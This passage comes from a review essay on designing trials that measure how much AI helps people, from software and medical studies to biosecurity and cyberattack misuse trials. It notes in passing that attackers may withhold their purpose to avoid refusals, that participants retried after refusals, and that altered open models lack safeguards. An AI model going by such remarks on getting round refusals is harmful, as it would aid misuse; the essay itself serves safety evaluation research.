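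METR considered running shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to accept the rules. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. This would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would make heavy users even less willing to join and require more participants to detect the same effect. If a biology trial like Active Site's recruited daily AI users, it would have to ask half of them to give up AI for weeks.

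### Letting everyone use AI

Another option is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours to work, not counting time spent waiting for the AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

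This design gives heavy users less reason to refuse, and because the task is fixed, they cannot withhold tasks. Counting only active time also avoids confusion over what to record while an agent is running. However, the 1.8 figure measures one model's advantage over another, not uplift over working without AI. To estimate that uplift, researchers would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps similar people on a similar task compared with no AI, which would require the no-AI group that is hard to recruit. Skill still matters, because people used to an older model may not get the most out of a newer one straight away.

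Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on the kind of self-estimate that developers got wrong in 2025. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, knowing that people overestimate their gains may have lowered their answers, but the lower answers are not necessarily correct.

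### A trial of agents for reproducing research

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a much larger benefit in a small trial of a different programming task. Participants ran a research paper's published code and checked whether it produced a particular result from the paper. Five people worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person did five papers with an AI agent and five without any generative AI, in a random order, for a total of 50 sessions. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.8.

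The participants were five of the study's authors. All had a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of work, and because they had co-written a paper on AI agents, they probably knew more about such tools than most data scientists. They also knew which condition they were in and may have hoped for a certain result. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published detailed session logs so that others could check the work.

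The participants' skill with AI had little chance to affect the outcome. Everyone used the same agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, and started it with the same prompt, which told it to stop and ask for help if it failed two or three times on the same error. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything itself once started. The researchers had in effect written their own skill into the prompt, so less skilled participants could have done about as well in most sessions. Human input mattered in the other six. In one, the agent spent a long time on the wrong approach before it stopped to suggest another, which worked once the participant approved it.

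Each session in the trial had a three-hour limit. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached it before producing a result, and none of the sessions with AI did. Nadgir and colleagues did not correct for these unfinished attempts, so the true ratio is probably higher than 2.11.

The contrast with METR's first trial fits the idea that AI helps more with unfamiliar code. Participants here had read at most the abstract of each paper beforehand, while METR's developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. But the agent was also much newer than the tools of early 2025, and getting existing code to run is a narrower task than changing it to meet a large project's standards. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the two results.

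## Medical trials with trained and untrained users

METR could not separate the effect of developers' practice with AI from the effect of improvements in the tools. Several similar medical trials offer other evidence on user skill, because their participants had anywhere from no AI training to about 20 hours of it. In most of these trials, participants work through short written descriptions of patients, called vignettes. In two large trials without training, people given a model did little or no better than people without one. In a trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course, AI access raised scores by 27.5 percentage points. The course may explain part of this larger gain, but the trials also differed in many other ways.

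### Members of the public with chatbots

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

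The models alone, given the full text of each scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers sampled, the participant's first message left out some of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, so many participants saw a correct answer and didn't use it. Out of 100 cases, about 25 correct answers were lost between the scenario and the model's reply, and at least 35 more between the reply and the participant's final answer.

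A course on writing prompts might recover some of the first group. It would do less for the second, because the models' answers often included several possible conditions and a person without medical knowledge has little basis for choosing among them.

### Doctors without training in prompting

Doctors do have that knowledge, but it did not close the gap in a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran at the end of 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The researchers gave no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never. Graders scored the final diagnosis, the evidence for and against three possible diagnoses, and the proposed next steps.

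The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI (2 to 30). The model is now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the trial prompted much of the later work on training.

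Chat records survived for 22 of the 25 doctors in the AI arm, and all 22 had used the model, so low use does not explain the result. In the model-alone test, however, the researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and entered it with the full case, whereas the doctors improvised and spent a median of less than nine minutes on each case.

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting, or ready-made prompts built into hospital software, might help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test this or the other proposed explanations, such as doctors sticking to their first idea and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it.

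The trial tests the effect of practice only indirectly, by comparing doctors according to their earlier use of the chatbot. AI access lowered scores by 0.5 points among doctors who had used the chatbot less than once a month and raised them by 5 points among those who had used it more often. The published intervals imply that the gap between these two effects could be anywhere from about −8 to 19 points, so practice might have made no difference or a very large one.

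The kind of task may also matter. The same three institutions ran another trial with GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors answered questions without clear right answers about how to manage a patient's care. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, AI access raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes to each case. The diagnostic trial had a different result with the same model and similar doctors. The review suggests that the difference could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model.

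### Trained doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) led a trial with a similar task and much more training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 licensed doctors in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025. According to LUMS, all the doctors completed 20 hours of training, including practice in recognising when the AI was wrong. The researchers randomised them only after the training. The control arm could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

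| | Goh and colleagues | Qazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| AI training | None | About 20 hours, both arms |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without AI | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with AI | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% (mean) |
| Adjusted effect of AI access | 2 points | 27.5 points |

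The confidence interval for the 27.5-point effect runs from 22.8 to 32.2, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, even after their 20 hours of training, which is where the 83% in the table comes from. Novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's biology study also scored lower than the AI alone on several tests.

LUMS reports that the doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which tended to involve warning signs or context that the model had missed.

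### What the comparison can show

Doctors using AI scored similarly in the two trials, with the Pakistani doctors slightly lower. Most of the difference in uplift comes from the control arms, whose scores were about 31 points apart. The scores are not exactly comparable, since the trials had different graders and may have used different cases. Still, the table gives no sign that trained doctors reached a level that untrained doctors could not, although a reader who saw only the two effects might think so.

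The American doctors' starting point left them less room to improve. A rough way to allow for this is to compare the AI arm's gain over the control arm with the gap between the control arm and the model alone. The gain was 2 of 18 points in the American trial, or about a ninth of the gap, and 29 of 40 points in the Pakistani trial, or about seven tenths. Even a gain of 8 points, the top of the American trial's confidence interval, would have been less than half of the 18-point gap.

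So the Pakistani doctors probably benefited more from their model. Training is one possible reason. Another is that doctors will readily take a model's suggestion when they have no firm idea of the diagnosis, but may defend a plausible diagnosis of their own. GPT-4o may also have been easier to use than GPT-4, and by 2025 many people had more experience with chatbots.

As in Active Site's trial, both arms took the training, so the result is the effect of AI access among trained people, not of the course. If untrained doctors using GPT-4o would have scored 70%, the course added about 1 point to the AI arm's score; if they would have scored 50%, it added about 21. The trial would have produced the same 27.5-point result in both cases.

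According to the abstract, the result nevertheless underscores "the critical need for AI education". That may be good advice, but this design can't test it. Doctors who finish a 20-hour course are also likely to be more interested in AI than the average doctor, so the result may not apply to typical doctors. Some doctors in the control arm may have tried less hard because they had learned to use a tool and then weren't allowed to use it, which would exaggerate the uplift.

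### Short courses combined with access

Other studies found large gains after far less training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, randomly assigned 192 doctors in China to one of two five-minute lessons. One group learned to use ChatGPT, then answered questions about childhood asthma with it. The other learned to search the medical literature, then answered with ordinary internet search. Both groups also had the national treatment guideline. The ChatGPT group averaged 72 out of 100. The search group averaged 50, about the same as all participants had averaged before the lessons.

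The groups differed in both their lesson and their tools, so the 22-point difference combines the effects of both. Most of it probably came from access, because 93% of the doctors had never used ChatGPT and a five-minute lesson is unlikely to have made them highly proficient. If so, there is less reason to credit the similar-sized gain in Pakistan to 20 hours of training. Doctors from leading hospitals in eastern China, who had scored highest at the start, gained the least, which also fits the idea that people with weaker starting scores gain more from access.

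*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) tested 326 doctors from 39 countries before and after a 1.5-hour online course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%. The doctors could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the effect of the course again can't be separated from the effect of access, and there was no control arm. Two groups took the two sets of questions in opposite orders, which accounts for differences in difficulty between the sets but doesn't separate the effects of the course and access. Only about a fifth of the eligible volunteers completed the study, and they may have been unusually keen.

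Researchers can also supply the skill themselves. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students used a standard prompt, and staff made sure the students entered all the information about each case. This prevents the problem of missing information that Bean and colleagues found. The researchers acknowledge that, because of the standard prompt, they may have overestimated performance in ordinary use. Such a study is more useful for judging what a well-designed tool could do than for predicting what people would achieve with a blank chat window.

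### Trials that randomised instruction

No medical trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to a substantial AI course or no course, and then measured how much AI access helped each group. The nearest equivalent tested a short reminder on members of the public. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) asked all 300 participants to use a chatbot to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. It randomly assigned each person to ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat, and randomly selected who would be reminded to ask about the possible consequences of their medical options.

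Raters who did not know who had received the reminder scored the chatbots' answers against two checklists for good health information. Without the reminder, the answers earned about 17% of the available points on one checklist and 13% on the other. The reminder raised both scores by a little under half a standard deviation, judging from the published statistics, with no clear difference between the three chatbots. Even with the reminder, the answers fell well short of the standards.

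The trial is good evidence that instruction can improve answers, because everyone had AI and only the reminder differed. The reminder had a small effect on prompts, raising their average length from 7.3 words to 8.2. In a separate experiment, well-informed prompts written by the researchers had a much larger effect, so participants' prompts could have been much better. But ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum even with the researchers' prompts, so better instruction could not have made up for everything the models left out.

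Rebitschek and colleagues measured the text on the screen, not what people understood or decided. This matters because participants in Bean and colleagues' transcripts often left a correct answer from the conversation out of their final answer. Rebitschek and colleagues' trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the reminder increased uplift.

Among people who did not get the reminder, those with more experience of language models obtained better information, while those who used them more often for health questions obtained worse. Neither factor was randomised, but the result is another reason not to treat frequency of use as a measure of skill.

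Studies outside medicine suggest which habits a longer course might change. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared school science students who had taken an AI literacy lesson with students who had not. After accepting a vague prompt, the trained students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, and the others 28%. The trained students also judged the correctness of answers more accurately, at least when the prompt was specific.

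In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), sixty people ranked items for survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in either general prompting or avoiding sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. When users' mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, both the AI's feedback and the users' final rankings got worse. The researchers concluded that training alone may not be enough. The study had no untrained group, so it could not show how much the training helped.

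### Wrong advice and trained doctors

A second trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained to use AI would notice bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting and how to evaluate AI answers critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six vignettes. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

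Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect the other cases, the loss on the flawed cases would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss would be larger still among doctors who read the bad advice.

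The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have lost more. The 14-point loss is also not an estimate of the harm in everyday use, because the tool was wrong in half of all cases and the unmodified model seems to have been much more reliable. Realistic errors would be rarer, but that might make them harder to notice.

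Overreliance also occurs with other AI tools and among other clinicians. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that in nine of ten studies, clinicians performed worse when they received incorrect AI advice. In ten of eleven, their existing attitudes to AI, such as how much they trusted it, influenced whether they accepted its recommendations. A course that makes people more enthusiastic about AI could therefore raise scores when the model is right and lower them when it is wrong. Qunaibi and colleagues found that doctors were more confident in AI's accuracy after the 1.5-hour course, but their test could not show whether the doctors had become better at recognising its mistakes.

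An uplift study that trains its participants should therefore measure how often they accept correct advice separately from how often they reject incorrect advice, because the average score combines the two. If the model is right 90% of the time, a course that teaches participants to accept all of the model's advice will look successful, even though they will accept incorrect advice in the other 10% of cases.

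### Which lessons apply to laboratory and covert work

Missing information is probably a bigger problem in a laboratory. Vignettes give the relevant facts in writing, so a user can paste them into a chat window. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their cases did not test patient interviews or data collection. In a wet lab, the user has to notice that something looks wrong, decide that it matters and describe or photograph it. Active Site's participants often did not upload images, which resembles the incomplete first messages in Bean and colleagues' study. A model's high score when working alone on written cases is therefore an even weaker guide to how much it will help users with hands-on work.

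The amount of training is harder to generalize. The 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial were 16 times as long as its 75-minute test, whereas Active Site's four-hour course was a fortieth of the time available in the laboratory. People on a long project can learn as they work, so a course beforehand may matter less. They also get feedback that doctors working on vignettes do not. A failed experiment can show them that the advice was wrong, although it may waste days of work, and a novice may blame their own technique instead. Planted errors could therefore reduce performance more or less in a 75-minute test than in a project lasting several weeks.

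Most medical trials also tested one person reading static text. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomised studies have examined AI support during a consultation. In a more hurried setting, a simulated trauma exercise, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) randomly gave ChatGPT to some teams of final-year students (*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*). Unstructured access did not improve the teams' performance and may have disrupted their discussions. The study had only 41 students, so it is weak evidence about teams in general, but it is a reason not to assume that results from individuals at a desk apply to groups doing practical work.

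The participants in these trials had no reason to hide what they were doing. A doctor can describe a case in full, show the answer to a colleague and look up the correct treatment. Someone working in secret may leave out their purpose or important details to avoid a refusal, and may have nobody to check the answer. Both problems would plausibly reduce the benefit of AI, and a course on ordinary medical cases would not prepare people for either. The medical trials do not measure how large that reduction would be.

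## How studies can represent skilled and motivated adversaries

Researchers who study AI misuse cannot recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins such as students, professional biologists or their own colleagues. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that these stand-ins differ systematically from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. McCaslin and colleagues add that an AI company's employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know far more about the field. How well a result applies to attackers therefore depends on whom the researchers choose, how they train and pay participants, and how much time they allow.

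### Which adversary a study represents

Adversaries differ so much that no single sample and hour cap suits them all.

| Adversary | Likely resources | Suitable participants | Suitable hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Little field knowledge, ordinary AI skill, spare time and savings | People without a relevant degree, grouped by AI skill | Weeks or months, with a record of who gives up and when |
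| Trained biologist | Field knowledge, perhaps a laboratory at work | Specialists with varied AI skill | Days for a written plan, months for laboratory work |
| Skilled AI user without field training | Strong AI skill, home-made software tools, spare time | People who pass a test of AI skill but know little biology | As for the lone novice, plus time to build tools |
| Funded team | Several specialists working full time, money for equipment and advice | Teams with complementary skills | Months |

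In the invented 100-unit task described earlier, people complete 1 unit an hour without AI and 1.5 units an hour with it, after 10 hours of learning. A newcomer to AI finishes in about 77 hours and a practised user in about 67. With a 70-hour cap, every practised user finishes and no newcomer does, so a study would find the largest possible uplift in completion for practised users and none for newcomers. Three newcomers who split the work evenly need about 32 hours each with AI and 33 without it, because all three have to learn the tool. Three practised users need about 22 hours each. Existing AI skill can therefore matter more to a team with little time than to one person with no deadline.

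*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that organised groups can turn information into practical capacity by pooling skills and equipment. It predicts that states will gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, although a small improvement could have greater consequences. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that people who rely on uplift trials often have to judge how far the results apply without knowing where a study's assumptions no longer hold.

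A cybersecurity trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute separated its results by skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks and gave half the participants access to AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

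Most of these estimates were not statistically significant. If the trial had two equal-sized skill groups and completion rates of around 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would run from about −16 to 42 points. The trial grouped participants by technical skill, so it does not show what a practised AI user without technical training could do.

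### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics of Active Site's trial argue that it studied the wrong people. They expect experts to benefit from a new model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. A company that waits until novices succeed would then notice the danger late. Some past attackers also had advanced training. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior US biodefence researcher.

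The usual argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 5 experts would attempt an attack. If AI raises each expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.5 expected successes. If it raises each novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 1, but if it raises that chance only to 0.11%, it adds 0.1. Which group matters more therefore depends on a change far too small to measure directly. A trial would need about 23,500 novices in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting even the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

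No laboratory trial will be that large. Studies of novices must therefore use easier tasks or measure partial progress, then infer from those results how likely the rare complete success is. Studies of experts can use harder tasks, but it is difficult to recruit many experts. It is also uncertain whether experts benefit first. OpenAI's early biology study suggested that they do and the cybersecurity trial suggested the opposite, but both results were imprecise.

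### What practitioners advise about AI skill

Paskov and colleagues describe AI literacy, their term for what amounts to tool proficiency, as a threat to both external and internal validity. If participants are more or less skilled than the attackers of interest, the result may not apply to people outside the study, which is a problem of external validity. Skill can also act as a confounder, which threatens internal validity by making it unclear whether AI access caused the difference between the arms.

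The interviewees' proposals included:

- measuring AI skill and admitting only people at the right level
- randomising separately within levels of experience
- giving participants introductory training
- adjusting for skill in the analysis

Screening and training change the skill level that a study represents. Randomising each skill group separately only makes the comparison between the arms fairer. Adjusting for skill can also show how uplift varies with skill, if enough skilled people took part.

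Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees preferred trained or experienced participants for tests of maximum capability, which is sensible. However, the paper mentions only "several" interviewees, so "most" could be only a few people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says AI literacy and field expertise are expected to influence the size of AI's effect most, and recommends measuring both before randomising. The expectation about AI literacy is based more on plausibility than on data. Neither OpenAI nor Active Site found that people with more AI experience clearly gained more, although both relied on self-reported experience. The guidelines are also new, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following them improves studies.

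### Training to a tested standard

Most studies train people for a fixed time, and some participants finish without learning to use the tool well. Researchers could instead keep training people until they pass a practical test. The test might require them to find planted mistakes in a model's answer, use a photograph to get useful help from a model, or decide what to do when two models disagree. If the test uses an unrelated subject, it will not teach participants anything about the main task.

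Training participants until they pass a test of AI use would give the study a known minimum level of skill. It would also take little time compared with a long trial. Doubling Active Site's four-hour course would have taken extra time equal to less than 3% of the hours participants could spend in the laboratory. The main difficulty is designing a test that predicts good use of AI on the real task, and a new model could make the test outdated within months.

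Requiring participants to pass a skill test also changes who takes part. Those who pass are probably more persistent and generally better at research, so the result applies only to people who can pass. That may be acceptable in a study of skilled adversaries, but it would be misleading in a study of ordinary novices.

Researchers need to give the test before they randomise. In the earlier invented example, skilled people score 35 points without AI and 55 with it, and the whole control arm averages 31. If the researchers tested only the AI arm and dropped everyone who failed, they would compare 55 with 31 and report an uplift of 24 points, when the true uplift for skilled people is 20.

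Training both arms keeps the course from inflating the result, but it may tempt people in the control arm to cheat or make them try less hard. For fairness, the *Principles and Guidelines* suggest offering the control arm AI access after the study. Promising this access might also make the restriction easier to accept.

### Recruiting enough skilled people

If a fifth of volunteers are skilled with AI, a typical trial of 110 people has only about eleven skilled people in each arm. Researchers could instead measure skill first and recruit equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people. A trial of the same size would then have 27 or 28 skilled people per arm, and the standard error of their estimated uplift would fall by more than a third. The researchers could reweight the results to match any assumed mix of skilled and unskilled attackers.

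A study needs fewer participants if it aims to detect only a large effect, and the reduction is greater when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that a study should have a 95% chance of detecting. If 6.6% of skilled people finished a task without AI, the rate in Active Site's control arm, a study would need about 55 skilled people per arm to have that chance of detecting a rise to 33%. It would need more than 500 per arm to detect a doubling.

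In the essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. If a fifth of volunteers are skilled, a trial that enrolls everyone would need 550 people to include 110 skilled ones, at a cost of nearly $7 million. Screening volunteers first and enrolling only the skilled ones would cost about $1.4 million plus the cost of screening. Both figures are rough because many of the costs are fixed. Righetti thinks a shortage of capable staff is a greater obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

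Even skilled people may barely use the AI a study gives them. The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore suggest a second analysis of the effect on people who used the AI as assigned. If the average gain across the AI arm is 5.6 points, and a fifth of the arm ignored the AI and gained nothing, the average gain among users is 5.6/0.8, or 7 points. This figure may be closer to the gain of an attacker who has sought out AI. It is too high if the people classed as non-users benefited from occasional use.

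### Measuring progress at several time limits

Recording progress at several time limits, such as 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours, helps researchers tell whether AI only speeds people up or gets them past a problem that would otherwise stop them.

Researchers could also pay a random sample of the unfinished participants in each arm to continue past the time limit. If they sample half, each sampled person counts twice in the estimate of how many participants would finish by the later limit. The sample needs to be random because people who volunteered for extra work would be unusually persistent. The estimate could still be biased if many of those chosen refuse.

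Paskov and colleagues found that contamination and changes to the model become more likely the longer a trial runs. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same public model had started to refuse more requests. Developers can prevent such changes by giving researchers a fixed version, but a long study may then measure a model that attackers no longer use.

Study time outside the official sessions matters too. Active Site did not allow evening study, but two hours every evening would have added 112 hours over eight weeks to the 156 available in the laboratory. Researchers could allow such study and ask participants to log it, but people in the control arm would then have many unsupervised hours when they could use AI.

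### Paying for success

McCaslin and colleagues recommend paying participants an hourly wage suited to their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because threat models often involve highly motivated and persistent people.

Critics of Active Site's trial described its pay as hourly and suggested adding a bonus for completing the tasks. They overlooked a bonus that Hong and colleagues report was paid "upon completion of the protocol". Hong and colleagues don't give the amount or say whether "protocol" means the laboratory work or the whole study. In medical trials, a protocol is usually the plan of the study, so the bonus may have rewarded participants only for staying until the end. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. The critics may still be right that nothing rewarded success.

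A large prize for completing such a hard task would be a weak incentive. If 6.6% of people finish, a $1,000 prize is worth $66 on average. At $28 an hour, the lower of the two pay rates in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, someone who attended every session would earn almost $4,400. Bonuses for intermediate steps would motivate more people, but participants might rush towards the next paid step and neglect work that helps later.

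Bonuses also give participants in the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Some of their interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. In a study that pays bonuses, an amnesty would work only if participants who confessed could keep the money.

Rewards for success can affect the arms differently even if nobody cheats. People with AI may try harder because they think they have a better chance of winning. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of each attack, and suggested that AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A determined attacker would not need the extra motivation, so the measured uplift would be too high for that attacker. Logs of active working time can show whether one arm worked longer, but adjusting for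 time worked is risky because AI also changes how long the work takes.

### Teams and pairs

Trials with teams represent an organised group more closely, but they need many more people. Ninety people split between two arms give 45 results per arm if they work alone, but only 15 if they work in teams of three. The individual trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect would have to be about 1.0 for the team trial to have the same chance, assuming team scores vary as much as individual ones.

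Teams also change the effective level of AI skill. If a fifth of people are skilled with AI, 49% of randomly formed teams of three will include at least one skilled person (1 − 0.8³). A team that gives this person all the AI work may perform as though every member were skilled. Team results can therefore greatly overstate what an average lone attacker would gain.

Anthropic has paired biologists with AI specialists, which avoids having to train each biologist. Choosing a fair comparison is difficult, however. For example, if a biologist working alone scores 40 points, a biologist with a good internet researcher scores 50, and a biologist with an AI specialist and a model scores 65, the pair with AI gains 25 points over the lone biologist. Of those, 10 come from having a second capable person, and the other 15 come from AI and the specialist's skill with it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly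 recommend comparing groups that have AI with groups that do not.

Trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run than trials with novices, according to METR's essay. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and dual-use work needs closer oversight.

### Letting each expert serve as their own comparison

A researcher with three years of laboratory experience and a professor with twenty are both experts, but their scores may differ widely. In a crossover design, each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half of the participants start with AI, and the other half start without it.

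Let σ be the standard deviation of scores, N the number of experts and ρ the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks. The variance of the estimated uplift is 4σ²/N if the experts are split into two arms, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N if everyone does both tasks in a crossover design. With a correlation of 0.6, the crossover variance is one fifth as large, so 12 experts give as precise an estimate as 60 would in separate arms, though each of the 12 has to work twice as long.

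This design, which critics propose for Active Site's successors, removes differences in how well experts perform without AI, but not in how much they gain from it. It therefore solves only part of the problem of differences between experts, though the critics think it avoids the problem entirely. If the younger researcher gains 15 points and the professor 2, the average gain still depends on how many people of each kind take part.

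Learning can also carry over from one task to the next. Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points, and people who use it first retain 4 of those points on the second task. Their measured gain is 6 points, the gain of those who start without AI is 10, and the study reports the average, 8. Alternating the order does not correct this. The design is therefore best for short tasks that teach little that would help with the other tasks, and these are usually written. It is less suitable for wet-lab work, because people cannot unlearn a technique before their second attempt. However, many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found written planning tasks "highly dubious" as a proxy for a realistic threat.

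### Reporting the best performers and the model alone

One capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster, which is a reason to report the best performers as well as the average. However, the best score tends to rise with the size of the group. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 people will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A larger trial would therefore produce a more alarming top score even if the model were the same.

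Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a percentile in advance and comparing it between the arms. The 90th percentile in an arm of 77 people still depends on about eight of them, so the estimate will be imprecise. The comparison also doesn't identify who gained most from AI, since the top people in the AI arm might have ranked at the top without it.

Model-alone scores cost little to collect. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using them in a synergy ratio,

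S = score of people with AI / the higher of the scores for people alone and AI alone.

In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, novices with AI scored 25.3% on the molecular biology test and the best model alone scored 49.2%, so S was about 0.5. A value above 1 means people and AI achieve more together than either does separately. A low value may partly reflect the cleaner questions and better tools that engineers gave the model. For laboratory work, researchers can usually test the model alone only on planning and interpretation.

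### Whether volunteers understate the threat

A trial may underestimate or overestimate what attackers could achieve with AI. Attackers may work for longer than volunteers, adapt an openly available model to their purpose, or pay for advice. But studies also give volunteers resources that attackers may lack, such as the laboratory and materials Active Site provided, and volunteers do not have to work in secret.

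A factor that makes attackers more successful does not necessarily increase the uplift, because it may help people without AI just as much.

| Difference from a typical volunteer | Attacker's chance of success | Likely uplift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | Higher | Higher if people without AI get stuck, lower if they catch up |
| Better tools built around the model | Higher | Higher |
| Advice from human experts | Higher | Often lower, since the advice can replace AI |
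| No laboratory or materials | Lower | Higher or lower, depending on whether AI helps to obtain them |
| Need to avoid detection | Lower | Higher if AI replaces asking people, lower if the attacker avoids monitored models |
| Refusals and other safeguards | Lower | Lower |

Safeguards were active in the cybersecurity trial, and Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the people with AI access met refusals. Of those, 40% had to make three or more further attempts. Active Site's volunteers used models without safety classifiers. Someone running an altered open model would be similarly unrestricted, but the model would usually be weaker.

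Access to a laboratory shows why the overall direction is unclear. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the bench work from 10% to 14%, close to the ratio that Active Site estimated for a typical task. If only one attacker in ten can obtain a laboratory, the overall chance rises from 1% to 1.4%. The trial's 4-point uplift would then be ten times the real difference, although its ratio of 1.4 would still be right. If AI also doubled the chance of obtaining a laboratory, the overall chance would rise from 1% to 2.8%. The difference of 1.8 points would still be smaller than in the trial, but the ratio of 2.8 would be twice as large.

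The claim that volunteers understate the threat is most convincing for a funded team that already has a laboratory, skilled AI users and months to work, and least convincing for a lone novice who has to find equipment and stay hidden.

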